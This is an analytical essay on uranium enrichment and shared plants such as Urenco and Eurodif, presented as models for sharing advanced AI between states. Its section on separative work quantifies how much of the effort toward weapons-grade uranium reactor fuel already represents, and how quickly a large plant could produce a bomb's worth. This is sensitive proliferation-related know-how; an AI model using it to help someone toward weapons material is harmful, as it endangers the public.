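# Multinational uranium enrichment and Urenco as models for sharing AI between states

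## Uranium enrichment and the idea of sharing it between states

Uranium enrichment increases the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily. Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, and a plant that makes their fuel can also make material for nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, governments have looked for ways to supply many states with fuel without each running its own enrichment plant. The best-known result is Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together.

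The United States Geological Survey (USGS) counts 416 power reactors in 31 countries. Three suppliers, Rosatom of Russia, Orano of France and Urenco, hold most of the capacity that enriches uranium for foreign customers. Most states that have to trust a foreign supplier have only a few reactors each. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Glaser (2009) estimated that about 80% of the world's nuclear energy came from countries with their own enrichment plant or a stake in a consortium. Among the big users that need enriched fuel, only South Korea and Ukraine had neither.

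Advanced artificial intelligence raises a similar problem, since few states can build it and many want to use it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run and alter the model. Under hosted access, the model runs on its owner's machines, so users receive its outputs without getting access to the weights.

### How a centrifuge plant works

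Uranium from the mine contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Ordinary power reactors use fuel with about 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium below 20% is classed as low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched (HEU). Weapons typically use about 90%. The two isotopes are nearly identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by just over 1%.

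A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. Molecules with the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off the two streams separately. Each centrifuge enriches a small flow of gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them in a cascade, in parallel to handle more gas and in series to raise the enrichment. Enriched uranium comes out at one end of the cascade and depleted waste, called tails, at the other.

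An older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the same gas through porous membranes. It needs over a thousand stages to reach reactor grade and uses a great deal of electricity, and centrifuges have replaced it nearly everywhere. The change made fuel cheaper but secret plants harder to detect. In 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear sites, convened an expert group. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), estimates that a good-sized conference room could hold enough centrifuges to make the HEU for one weapon.

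Centrifuges have no built-in limit on how far they can enrich uranium. An operator with uranium enriched to 4% can feed it through the machines again, or re-pipe the cascade so that the gas passes through more stages. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, so it clears quickly when the feed changes. The IAEA experts thought an established plant might produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in as little as a few months if nobody stopped it. Inspectors can distinguish civilian from weapons use largely by measuring the enrichment of the gas in the pipes and of stray particles around the site.

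### Counting the work

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave every kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its concentration. A machine's output is then the value it adds. For a concentration x of uranium-235, the value function is

$$V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

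It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises toward either pure one. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, the separative work is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

Uranium does not vanish on the way, so the quantities of feed and tails follow from the three concentrations:

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}, \qquad W = F - P$$

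V is a pure number, so the answer comes out in kilograms. This is confusing at first, because a SWU measures effort rather than an amount of uranium. Course notes from MIT treat it as close to a unit of cost, because the bill for a separation job is the number of SWUs times the price of one.

Take one kilogram of uranium at 90%, made from natural uranium (0.711%) in a plant that leaves 0.3% in its tails. The plant needs 0.897/0.00411, or about 218.2 kg, of feed and throws away 217.2 kg. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. So

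$$\text{SWU} \approx 1.8 + 1253.8 - 1062.6 \approx 193$$

A plant can also do the same enrichment in two steps, stopping first at 4%. If the second step leaves tails of natural grade, which the plant can send back to the start, it takes 27.1 kg of 4% uranium and only about 50 SWU. Making the 27.1 kg takes the other 143 SWU, so roughly three quarters of the work toward weapon-grade material is complete when the uranium is still ordinary reactor fuel.

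This follows from the number of atoms that have to be removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment it contains 24, so most of the unwanted atoms are already gone. Going from 4% to 90% means removing nearly all of those 24.

The IAEA experts gave a lower share, six-tenths at 3.5% and nine-tenths at 20%. Most of the disagreement comes from the tails. A plant that strips the waste of its second step down to 0.3% uses less of the valuable 4% feed and does more work on it, so a smaller part of the total lies behind it at the start. The formula gives these shares, with 0.3% tails in the first step throughout:

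| Enrichment at the start of the second step | Work already done, second-step tails 0.3% | Work already done, second-step tails of natural grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 63% | 72% |
| 4% | 66% | 74% |
| 20% | 90% | 92% |

Enriching uranium to reactor grade does much of the work needed to reach weapons grade, but the exact percentage depends on the tails assay, the share of uranium-235 left in the depleted uranium. People who quote a single percentage have assumed a tails assay, even if they don't state it.

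The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its measure of one bomb's worth of HEU. That is 27.8 kg of uranium metal at 90% enrichment, which takes 5,360 SWU to produce by Barzashka and Oelrich's calculation. A large reactor takes in about twenty tonnes of 4% fuel a year, which requires roughly 105,000 SWU. A national plant just big enough to supply one such reactor therefore has about twenty times the capacity needed to produce enough HEU for one bomb a year.

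An enrichment plant can make more bombs' worth of HEU if it starts with reactor fuel instead of natural uranium. Barzashka and Oelrich worked with a slightly different reactor, which needs 27.5 tonnes at 3.3% and 109,000 SWU. A plant of that size could make enough HEU for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium. Starting from its own LEU, it could make enough for 52, or for 85 if the operators were willing to waste feed by leaving 1.2% in the tails. Commercial plants are far larger. The WISE Uranium Project lists Urenco's plant at Gronau in Germany at 3.5 million SWU a year. At that rate, a plant does one bomb's worth of separative work in under fourteen hours. Converting the plant would take much longer, but lack of capacity would not be the cause of the delay.

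What, then, does a state gain toward a weapon when somebody ships it reactor fuel? If it has centrifuges, perhaps hidden ones, it gains a lot. For each kilogram of HEU it can start from 27 kg of material where it would have needed 218, and with a quarter to a third of the work left to do. It would still have to turn the ceramic fuel back into gas, which is a chemical job and a known one. A state with no centrifuges cannot raise 4% uranium to 5%, however much of it sits in the warehouse. Delivered fuel shortens the path for a state that can already enrich, and it gives other states no way to start. (A reactor also breeds plutonium, which a state can extract from spent fuel by reprocessing. That is a separate road to a weapon, and for decades it was the one that worried people more.)

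### From 1946 to the 2005 expert group

The first plan for sharing enrichment distinguished between the plant and its product. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) advised the American government to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international agency and leave the rest to nations and private firms. It is known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

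The consultants classed enrichment "by any methods now known to us" as dangerous, together with uranium mining, plutonium production and research on explosives. They classed running a power reactor on "denatured" fuel, which could not be used in a bomb without further separation, as safe with "a minimum of reasonable supervision". Reactor-grade low-enriched uranium fits that description well, with uranium-238 as the denaturant. The consultants recognised that the safe activities were possible only if somebody carried on the dangerous ones, and guessed that about half of all atomic power would have to come from the international monopoly's own reactors. They also expected the division between safe and dangerous activities to change as techniques improved, and wanted an agency expert enough to keep revising it.

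The committee considered the risk of sharing knowledge separately from the risk posed by plants. In the covering letter, Acheson and his colleagues estimated that if the United States disclosed enough for others to judge the plan, a country able to build a bomb in five years might do so up to a year sooner.

Three months later the financier Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of everything potentially dangerous, and with plants in many parts of the world. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch insisted that punishment be fast because a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need twelve months, or less with secret preparation.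 Every later scheme for a shared plant has had to deal with the risk that the host country will seize it.

The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. In a telegram, Smith (1946) quoted the counter-proposal by the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, as an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch had offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the American stock only once an adequate control system was in operation. Neither side would go first, and the plan failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), writing when the spread of nuclear technology again worried governments, said Baruch's warnings had proved "all too accurate".

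The United States reversed its policy in 1953, when President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share nuclear knowledge and materials with countries that had none. According to Glaser, the United States also used the programme to win allies and export orders, and the Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and France were soon competing for the same clients. Inspection came later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

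The test, and forecasts of a reactor boom after the oil crisis, revived the multinational idea. The IAEA's study of regional fuel-cycle centres (1975–77) examined whether groups of states could pool their plants. It dealt mainly with reprocessing and found the scheme technically sound, but foresaw difficulties with technology transfer, physical protection of the material and obstruction by the host country. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE, 1977–80) was larger, eventually involving 66 countries, but its results were vaguer. Its participants concluded that no fuel cycle carried inherently less proliferation risk than another, and that technical fixes could not make up for weak political arrangements.

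People still use one argument from INFCE. Its working group on supply held that assured fuel and assurance against proliferation support each other. A state that can count on buying fuel has less reason to build a plant, and a state that relies on foreign fuel has more to lose by breaking its promises. But INFCE also conceded, in extracts that the IAEA experts reprinted, that a country's technological development and its wish for energy independence "may ultimately require" a plant of its own. If that is right, guarantees of supply can delay national enrichment but cannot be relied on to prevent it.

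Further committees met through the 1980s but produced no agreement that governments would sign. The IAEA experts attributed the failures mainly to disagreement over what non-proliferation commitments a state must make before it may take part. The proposals were generally technically sound and, at least on the forecasts of the time, economically viable, but they became less urgent when orders for reactors slowed.

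By 2003 the worry had shifted from plutonium to centrifuges. A black-market network around the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Libya and Iran, Iran's enrichment programme had come to light, and North Korea had expelled inspectors. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in *The Economist* that enrichment and reprocessing be restricted to plants under multinational control. The expert group, with members from 26 states, had seven months to follow up on his proposal.

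The group sorted the options by what happens to the plants. In the least ambitious type, ownership stays the same and states receive a guarantee of supply from the enrichment companies, a consortium of governments or the IAEA. Later fuel banks are of this type. Another type converts an existing national plant to multinational ownership. In the most ambitious, states build a new plant jointly. The IAEA experts listed arguments for and against each type but declined to rank them, saying that too much depended on the countries involved. Proposals followed quickly. In *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk*, Ruchkin counted thirteen by mid-2007 and described them all as coming from supplier states, although his list includes Austria, which has no enrichment plant.

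### What a partner actually receives

Two new joint plants can fall into the same ownership class even if one teaches its partners to build centrifuges and the other never lets them see inside one. The IAEA experts therefore graded two other things separately: how deeply a partner takes part, from buying the product up to joint research and construction, and how much of the technology it may learn. Together, their scales cover four things a state can get from a shared enterprise: product, ownership, a say in decisions, and technology.

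The product is either enriched uranium or the service of enriching uranium that the customer already owns. Supplying it requires no multinational institution when the market works. The experts cited a Finnish power station that had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years.

Ownership means holding a share of the capital, taking a share of the profits and losses, and often having a claim on part of the output. It can be purely financial, so a shareholder in an enrichment company doesn't need to know how its centrifuges work.

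A say in decisions means votes, or a veto, on matters such as who may buy, where the next plant is built and whether a third country may have the technology. Ownership often brings some of these powers, but governments can also hold them over a company whose shares they do not own. A veto lets a state block decisions but does not give it the ability to enrich uranium.

Technology is the only one of the four that lets a partner leave and build its own plant. The experts' scale of access to it runs from none, through knowing how to operate a plant and knowing how to assemble and maintain the machines, to full access. The hard cases are in the middle, because people who run a plant for years learn things that weren't listed in any contract.

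The IAEA experts thought the risk of sensitive technology leaking depended mainly on how much of it the partners could see. They linked the risk that a host would seize the plant, or hide a secret programme behind it, to siting the plant in a country that did not already have the technology. They expected diversion of material to become less likely the more deeply a mixed-nationality staff was involved, provided the staff did not collude. Involving foreign partners in running the plant therefore makes uranium harder to divert, but it also helps those partners learn how to enrich it. The experts thought Urenco's model suited partners who already had the know-how, and that the model of Eurodif, the French-led consortium in which only France held the sensitive technology, was better where most partners did not.

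## How three governments supervise Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany could each build centrifuges before they agreed to build them together. Bannink, of the Dutch nuclear archive Laka, traced the three programmes in a 2020 history of Urenco, written for a project with local groups opposed to its plants. The German work dated from the war and advanced in the late 1950s, when scientists returned from Soviet captivity with a smaller and more powerful machine. The Dutch began in 1954 and had 70 centrifuges in a test plant by 1968. Britain had enriched uranium by diffusion since 1953, but it had an efficient centrifuge design by 1966 and soon stopped developing diffusion. In December 1968, while the three governments were negotiating, all 70 Dutch machines imploded at once, and the Dutch kept this from the other two governments.

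The three countries pooled the work mainly for economic reasons. According to the IAEA experts, a purely national industry would have given each country a secure supply for its own reactors, but not at a competitive price. Together they could split the development costs and perhaps sell abroad. Bannink adds that Western Europe wanted to depend less on the United States, which enriched nearly all of Western Europe's uranium and did not let it reprocess the spent fuel.

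*Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of released British government papers, shows that Harold Wilson's government used the centrifuge to help its bid to join the Common Market. It limited the partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans to weaken France's leading role in Europe. An enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands and run by an international team. The three governments believed that joint management and political control would stop the technology from spreading, but the IAEA experts stated that non-proliferation was not the venture's explicit purpose.

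### The Treaty of Almelo

Ministers signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The British government published it in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Article I gives each country the right to an equal stake in joint companies that make centrifuges, run enrichment plants and do research.

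Article II sets up the Joint Committee. Each government sends one representative with one vote, the chair rotates every year, and every decision has to be unanimous. The committee's role varies with the subject:

| Matter | Role of the Joint Committee |
|---|---|
| Safeguards, secrecy classification and security procedures | Decides any question that arises |
| Information, licences, equipment or material going outside the three countries | Decides on each proposal |
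| Founding documents and ownership of the joint companies | Approves them and decides on any change |
| Sites of major installations | Approves the companies' proposals |
| Research that the governments pay for jointly | Approves the programmes |
| Technical or economic changes likely to affect the business significantly | Decides on measures or recommends them to the governments |
| Agreements with further countries | Advises the governments, which may sign jointly |

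Enriched uranium is among the materials in the second row, so selling it to any country outside the three requires all three votes. The committee can also issue directives on these matters, which the companies must carry out.

Because decisions must be unanimous, any one government can block a proposal, and the others would find it hard to override the veto. Article VIII lets a panel of three arbitrate by majority vote, but only in disputes about how to interpret or apply the treaty or a committee decision. A government's unwillingness to sell to a particular country is not obviously such a dispute. If one government does ask for arbitration, another can prevent it by objecting on security grounds.

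Article III makes the partnership exclusive. None of the three governments may enrich uranium commercially by centrifuge, or help anyone else to do so, except through the joint companies. A government that wants to start its own commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the programme to the partnership and wait four months for an answer. If the partnership declines, the government may go ahead, but it must then offer the results to the partnership and wait another four months before using them. In return, the companies must do their best to fill any order from the three countries, even if that means building new capacity. They must fill the order if the customer's country provides the extra money that the others won't.

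Annex I required each government to do what it could to get the joint company a free licence to its existing patents and know-how. The company would own whatever the joint research produced. Because the three countries' contributions were unlikely to be equal, the annex provided for a group with one member from each country to judge how much each country's earlier work had added to the first joint plant design. The company would pay royalties in that proportion. Article IV forbids a government to use what it learns from its partners outside the collaboration, unless they agree otherwise.

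The three governments follow a rule of secrecy toward everyone else. Article V and Annex II require a common policy on what to classify and set minimum standards for protecting it. A country that receives a secret document from a partner may not lower the document's classification without that partner's consent. Visitors to restricted areas need security clearance from their own country and written accreditation in advance. If classified material leaks, the country where the leak happened must report it "without delay" to the country the material came from, or to the Joint Committee if the material came out of the joint work.

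Each government, however, names its own agency to enforce these rules, and only the country where a leak occurred can investigate and prosecute it. The committee may call for reports from the agencies but has no inspectors, so it learns of a leak when the affected government chooses to report it.

Article VI contains the promises about weapons. The three governments undertake that nothing from the collaboration will help a state without nuclear weapons to get them, and the treaty expressly counts West Germany and the Netherlands among the states this covers. They also undertake that the joint companies will not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Britain already had the bomb, and the article does not stop it from using centrifuge technology for its own weapons outside the joint companies. (Britain's position in Urenco was the subject of a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of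 Foreign Affairs, *Ontwikkelingen Urenco Verenigd Koninkrijk* (2026), in June 2026.)

Article VII covers safeguards. The Dutch and Germans came under the inspection system of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Britain, which had not yet joined, used its own government's system of accounting for nuclear material. The partners agreed to consult and exchange visits so that each could check on the others. Any obligations to the IAEA applied in addition, and exports to other countries had to carry equivalent safeguards.

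### Separate designs and changing shares

The founders meant to develop one centrifuge and build it everywhere. A British minister told parliament in February 1972 that the pooling of technology had gone "smoothly" since the previous September (Hansard, 1972). But the IAEA experts reported that each country had already put a lot of money into its own design and would not give it up, and in 1974 the partners agreed to continue with all three until they could tell which worked best. Bannink gives an account less favorable to the Dutch, in which a joint evaluation had rejected their machine in 1973 and Almelo switched to a German model.

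The three countries were originally to pay equal shares of every plant, wherever it stood. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about when to build and how to sell, and the host country began to pay two thirds of the cost while the other two together paid one third. The host's share later rose to 90%. Demand was far below the 1970 forecasts, and according to Bannink the company made no profit until 1983. By then Urenco was mainly a joint sales office for three national companies, each able to design, manufacture and operate centrifuges by itself.

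A reorganisation in 1993 brought all the plants under a single owner, again held in equal thirds. It gave plant design to Britain, centrifuge manufacture to the Netherlands and research to Germany. For most of its first two decades, the partnership had a common treaty and secrecy rules but no common industry. The supervision continued through three different ways of paying for the plants, which suggests that it does not depend much on how the shares are split.

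In Hansard (1980), a British minister put Urenco's capacity at about 460 tonnes of separative work a year, or 460,000 SWU. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* gives 17.2 million SWU, some 37 times as much, from four plants in Capenhurst (England), Almelo (the Netherlands), Gronau (Germany) and Eunice (New Mexico). The company has more than 50 customers in over 20 countries. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) puts the planned increase at 2.5 million SWU across Almelo, Gronau and Eunice, with Almelo growing from 5.1 million to about 6.6 million by 2030.

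The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco. Two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third in equal parts. The German government supervises the company without owning any of it.

### What the company decides alone

The IAEA experts admired Urenco mainly for keeping politics and business apart, and found that this division had never disrupted operations. The Joint Committee handles safeguards, secrecy, technology transfer, sites and the suitability of customers, while the management and shareholders handle everything that concerns profit. When Urenco planned a plant in the United States, for example, the governments negotiated the terms on which secret technology could enter the country, and the company decided whether the plant was worth building. Treaties signed at Washington, Cardiff and Paris later extended the Almelo conditions to plants and partners in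 the United States and France.

The three governments leave much of Urenco's business to the company. The Joint Committee has no part in daily operations, though it meets periodically with the executives. According to the 2025 report, the board spent most of its time that year on plant expansions and large customer contracts. It approved a further extension at Almelo and proposed dividends totalling €300 million, and the company signed its largest contract ever, with the French utility EDF. Price, quantity and delivery dates in an export deal are commercial matters, but whether the country may have the uranium at all is a political decision.

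The separation is less clean than the experts suggested. The treaty lets the committee act on economic developments as well as political ones, and while the company was building its first 350 tonnes of capacity, the committee also had to approve the financially important clauses of its main contracts. More importantly, two of the three supervising governments also own shares in the company, so they can influence it without going through the committee. The extent to which they relied on their shares became clear only when they tried to sell them.

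### Uranium for Brazil

An export to Brazil was the first big test of the veto. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with a complete nuclear industry, with power reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Urenco was to enrich the fuel, which meant enlarging the plant at Almelo, and according to Bannink the Dutch consented in the Joint Committee in March 1976.

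The four governments later disagreed about the plutonium in Brazil's spent fuel. The Dutch wanted firm rules on who would store it. Britain and West Germany thought the existing IAEA safeguards were enough, and Brazil objected to conditions that other countries did not face. In December 1977 a new Dutch cabinet accepted a compromise. Brazil would keep the plutonium under an IAEA storage scheme if one existed by 1985, when Urenco's fuel would be ready for reprocessing. If none existed, the four governments would negotiate another arrangement.

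The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a now-declassified bulletin for senior American officials, reported that the Dutch parliament approved the expansion of Almelo around the start of February. But parliament demanded a firmer agreement on plutonium by 1981, when deliveries would begin, and wanted every new customer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities.

The CIA analysts thought the Dutch had little leverage, because their partners were willing to supply Brazil without them. Britain and West Germany could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had blocked the expansion. Some West German businessmen were disappointed that the Dutch parliament had approved it, since a refusal would have given them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau. The analysts expected the other two to move toward supplying Brazil on their own, at the risk of destroying the consortium.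 Bannink reports that both had also threatened to let the treaty lapse in 1981, since any member may leave on a year's notice once it has been in force for ten years.

When an MP asked whether Britain would use its veto, Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that there was "no need for a veto" (Hansard, 1978). In March 1978, between 45,000 and 50,000 people marched in Almelo against the expansion of the enrichment plant there.

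The partners stayed together, and on 1 September 1978 the Dutch and Brazilian governments exchanged notes, published in the Tractatenblad as *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1978). All the uranium, and any nuclear material that came from it, would fall under an existing safeguards agreement between Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA. Brazil could re-export it only with West German consent. Three days later, in notes also published in the Tractatenblad (1978), West Germany promised to obtain Dutch agreement before giving that consent for uranium from Almelo. This gave the Netherlands a veto over re-export of that uranium, although Brazil formally needed only West Germany's consent.

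The Dutch gained very little on plutonium. In Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*, a British minister told parliament that Brazil had already agreed in January to an IAEA storage scheme or, failing that, an improvised one. The September papers mostly added a timetable. If no IAEA scheme existed two years before reprocessing was due, the four governments would start work on their own scheme, and one of the two would be ready in time. This timetable appeared only in the Dutch ambassador's statement of how his government understood the notes. He said the partners shared this understanding and that he assumed Brazil did too.

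I think this outcome owes more to timing than to any weakness in the veto. The treaty entitled the Dutch to refuse in March 1976. Once they had agreed and the company had a contract, they were trying to improve the terms of a deal that their partners could take to court. Their partners also had their own centrifuges, which made the threat to leave believable. In 1981 it emerged that the plant at Capenhurst, not the one at Almelo, would enrich the Brazilian uranium.

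### The share sale that failed

In April 2013 the British government announced that it would sell its third of Urenco. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that Britain wanted to reduce its national debt, and that the two German utilities had wanted to sell for more than a decade and became more determined when Germany decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power. Any change of ownership needed the Joint Committee's unanimous approval.

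The Dutch government would have preferred to keep Urenco's ownership unchanged. In answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2013), the lower house, it said that the existing ownership best guaranteed non-proliferation, safety and supply because governments held a two-thirds majority of the shares. But it saw much less value in a minority stake beside private owners. In May 2013 the Dutch Ministry of Finance announced in *Deelnemingenbeleid Rijksoverheid* (2013) that it intended to sell as well, provided that those public interests were secured first.

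The conditions it had in mind went well beyond the treaty. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the three governments would have a say in new enrichment contracts and the appointment of directors, and could dismiss a director who exposed the company to proliferation risks. They would also approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and could take away its voting rights and veto later sales. The other sellers and the interested buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms.

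Hibbs and Rengifo still thought a sale would be fairly safe, because the governments guard the technology under the treaties and shareholders have no access to it. That is right about blueprints, but the Dutch list concerned an owner's influence over the company. An owner helps choose the directors and hears of plans early, whereas the Joint Committee mostly rules on proposals that reach it. The Dutch Council of State's advice, printed in the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2017), said that the British and Dutch shareholdings protected the public interests in Urenco at that time, and that the three states coordinated through the Joint Committee. The Dutch wanted a law to replace what they would lose with the shares.

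In February 2014, a motion by two members of the Dutch parliament, *Deelnemingenbeleid Rijksoverheid* (Van Hijum and Jansen, 2014), asked the government to class its Urenco shares as strategic and keep them rather than sell them. After long talks, the three governments had agreed on a Dutch bill by October 2016, but the German utilities then rejected both the bill and the change in company structure that it required. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament in *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid* (2017) that it could not submit the bill and saw no prospect of doing so, and ownership of the shares has not changed.

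No government cast a formal veto, as far as the public record shows. Because consent had to be unanimous, the Dutch could set conditions for theirs, and the private owners would not accept them. Britain gained nothing from three years of negotiation. The technology stayed with the same owners, which someone concerned mostly with proliferation will count as a success.

### Secrecy and parliaments

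Hibbs and Rengifo make the best case for unanimity. To loosen the controls, a buyer or an ambitious customer would have to win over all three governments, so the most cautious of them sets the limit. One European expert told Hibbs and Rengifo that if a shareholder pressed for something dangerous, "the Netherlands would say no". The Brazil affair weakens this argument somewhat, since the Dutch said yes in that case. Unanimity also protects only against transfers proposed to the committee, not against theft. The Dutch government did not tell the committee until June 1979 that A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge secrets from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s.

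Critics object that outsiders cannot judge how the committee uses its powers. Bannink's example is tritium, a gas that the United States needs for its nuclear weapons and makes in civilian power reactors. According to a 2014 American audit report he cites, the committee had agreed that Urenco could supply fuel for those reactors. The US government treats tritium production as military, but Urenco's legal argument was that the fuel mainly makes electricity and the tritium is a by-product. Laka asked for the committee's papers, and an Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy provisions override Dutch disclosure law. Bannink concludes that the papers will stay closed forever, and the treaty sets no date for their release.

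Parliaments have some influence, which in the Dutch case comes from powers over treaties and plants. The Dutch parliament debated the Treaty of Cardiff for two years before ratifying it, and in 1978 it could press its demands about Brazil because the Almelo plant needed its approval to expand. But it has no vote on what the Dutch representative does in the committee, and the notes that settled the Brazil dispute did not need its approval. In 2020, members were still asking how often anyone had reviewed the Treaty of Almelo since 1971 (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

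The case for secrecy is much stronger for rotor designs than for customers. A government may find it easier to refuse a customer in private, which is a reason to keep discussions confidential for a while, but hardly a reason to keep an export decision secret for fifty years. The Dutch government published the terms of the Brazilian deal within three months of signing it, and those terms contain nothing that would help anyone build a centrifuge.

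## Eurodif and sealed centrifuge plants: ownership without the technology

The three Urenco governments first discussed a European enrichment plant with France. France wanted gaseous diffusion, which it had mastered at its Pierrelatte plant, and the other three left to develop the centrifuge. Sweden dropped out too. That left Belgium, Italy and Spain as France's partners in Eurodif, founded in November 1973, according to Genton's 1980 report to the French Senate, *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*. Iran joined later.

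### Five investors and one plant

Eurodif built a single plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. Each partner supplied an agreed share of the capital and could claim the same share of the plant's separative work. A partner sent in natural uranium, the French operator enriched it, and the partner took the product away. Each partner had to take and pay for its share even if it had no reactors that could use the uranium.

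The most sensitive component of a diffusion plant is its porous membrane, known as the barrier. Only France held the barrier technology. The other partners had no access to it and no part in operating the plant.

Genton put the plant's full capacity at 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about a hundred reactors of 900 megawatts. In 1980 the partners' stakes, including those they held through other companies, were as follows:

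| Partner | Share of Eurodif | Output at full capacity (million SWU a year) | Reactors this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 51.5% | 5.6 | about 52 |
| Italy | 16.25% | 1.8 | about 16 |
| Belgium | 11.1% | 1.2 | about 11 |
| Spain | 11.1% | 1.2 | about 11 |
| Iran | 10% | 1.1 | about 10 |

Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a joint company with France that owned a quarter of Eurodif. France had 60% of Sofidif and Iran 40%.

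The partners argued hard over where to build. Genton conceded that the Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds, and that Italy had offered lower taxes. France got the plant only because its Atomic Energy Commission, the CEA, owned the process and used all its influence. French firms received about three quarters of the 15 billion francs spent on the plant. Genton noted that a French site also made the secret of the barriers much easier to protect and spared France the political risk of relying on a foreign country for a crucial step in fuelling its reactors. The other four partners had to accept that risk.

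Eurodif was an ordinary French company. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, French law alone governed how it operated. France, Belgium and Spain signed a convention about Eurodif in 1980, more than six years after the company was founded, but it dealt mainly with taxes and non-proliferation controls.

### Italy's surplus

Italy originally took 25% of Eurodif, according to Genton (the IAEA experts give 23%). At full capacity, that share was enough for about 25 large reactors, but Italy's nuclear programme was running late. Italy negotiated its share down to 16.25% and refused to sign the 1980 convention until those talks had succeeded.

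France seems to have taken over what Italy gave up. A declassified report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* puts France's direct holding at 28% when Italy still held 25%. By 1980 France's holding was 36.5%. The plant became less multinational as its partners' demand fell. The obligation to take and pay had given Italy a secure supply, but it also made Italy pay for its own bad forecast.

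### Iran's loan and Iran's fuel

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the CEA $1 billion to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. Arms Control Today reports that Iran also paid $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. Iran held 20% of Coredif as well, a company the partners set up in 1975 to study a second plant.

The government that came to power in the 1979 revolution was at first not interested in nuclear power. In June 1979 it told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its contracts. It also stopped meeting its financial obligations as a shareholder and made contradictory statements about whether it would keep its shares. Eurodif's first delivery of uranium to Iran was not due until January 1981. The company estimated its loss at nearly 9 billion francs over the following decade. It started arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris and,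 in October 1979, obtained an order freezing the $1 billion that the CEA owed Iran.

The dispute lasted twelve years. In *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), the courts considered, among other questions, whether companies could seize loan repayments due to a foreign state. The arbitrators made an award in April 1985, and an Iranian investment organisation asked the Paris Court of Appeal (1986) to annul it. France and Iran then agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, with France repaying $330 million of the loan. Iran's parliament ratified this agreement in May 1987, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

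In July 1991 the French and Iranian foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal, and France refused. According to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian need for the uranium. France also maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990.

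The settlement at the end of 1991 returned $1.6 billion to Iran for the loan and interest. Iran kept its indirect one-tenth stake in Eurodif but received no fuel. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to technology and "no right to take enriched uranium". By then France was also withholding the dividends on Iran's shares, because United Nations sanctions had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

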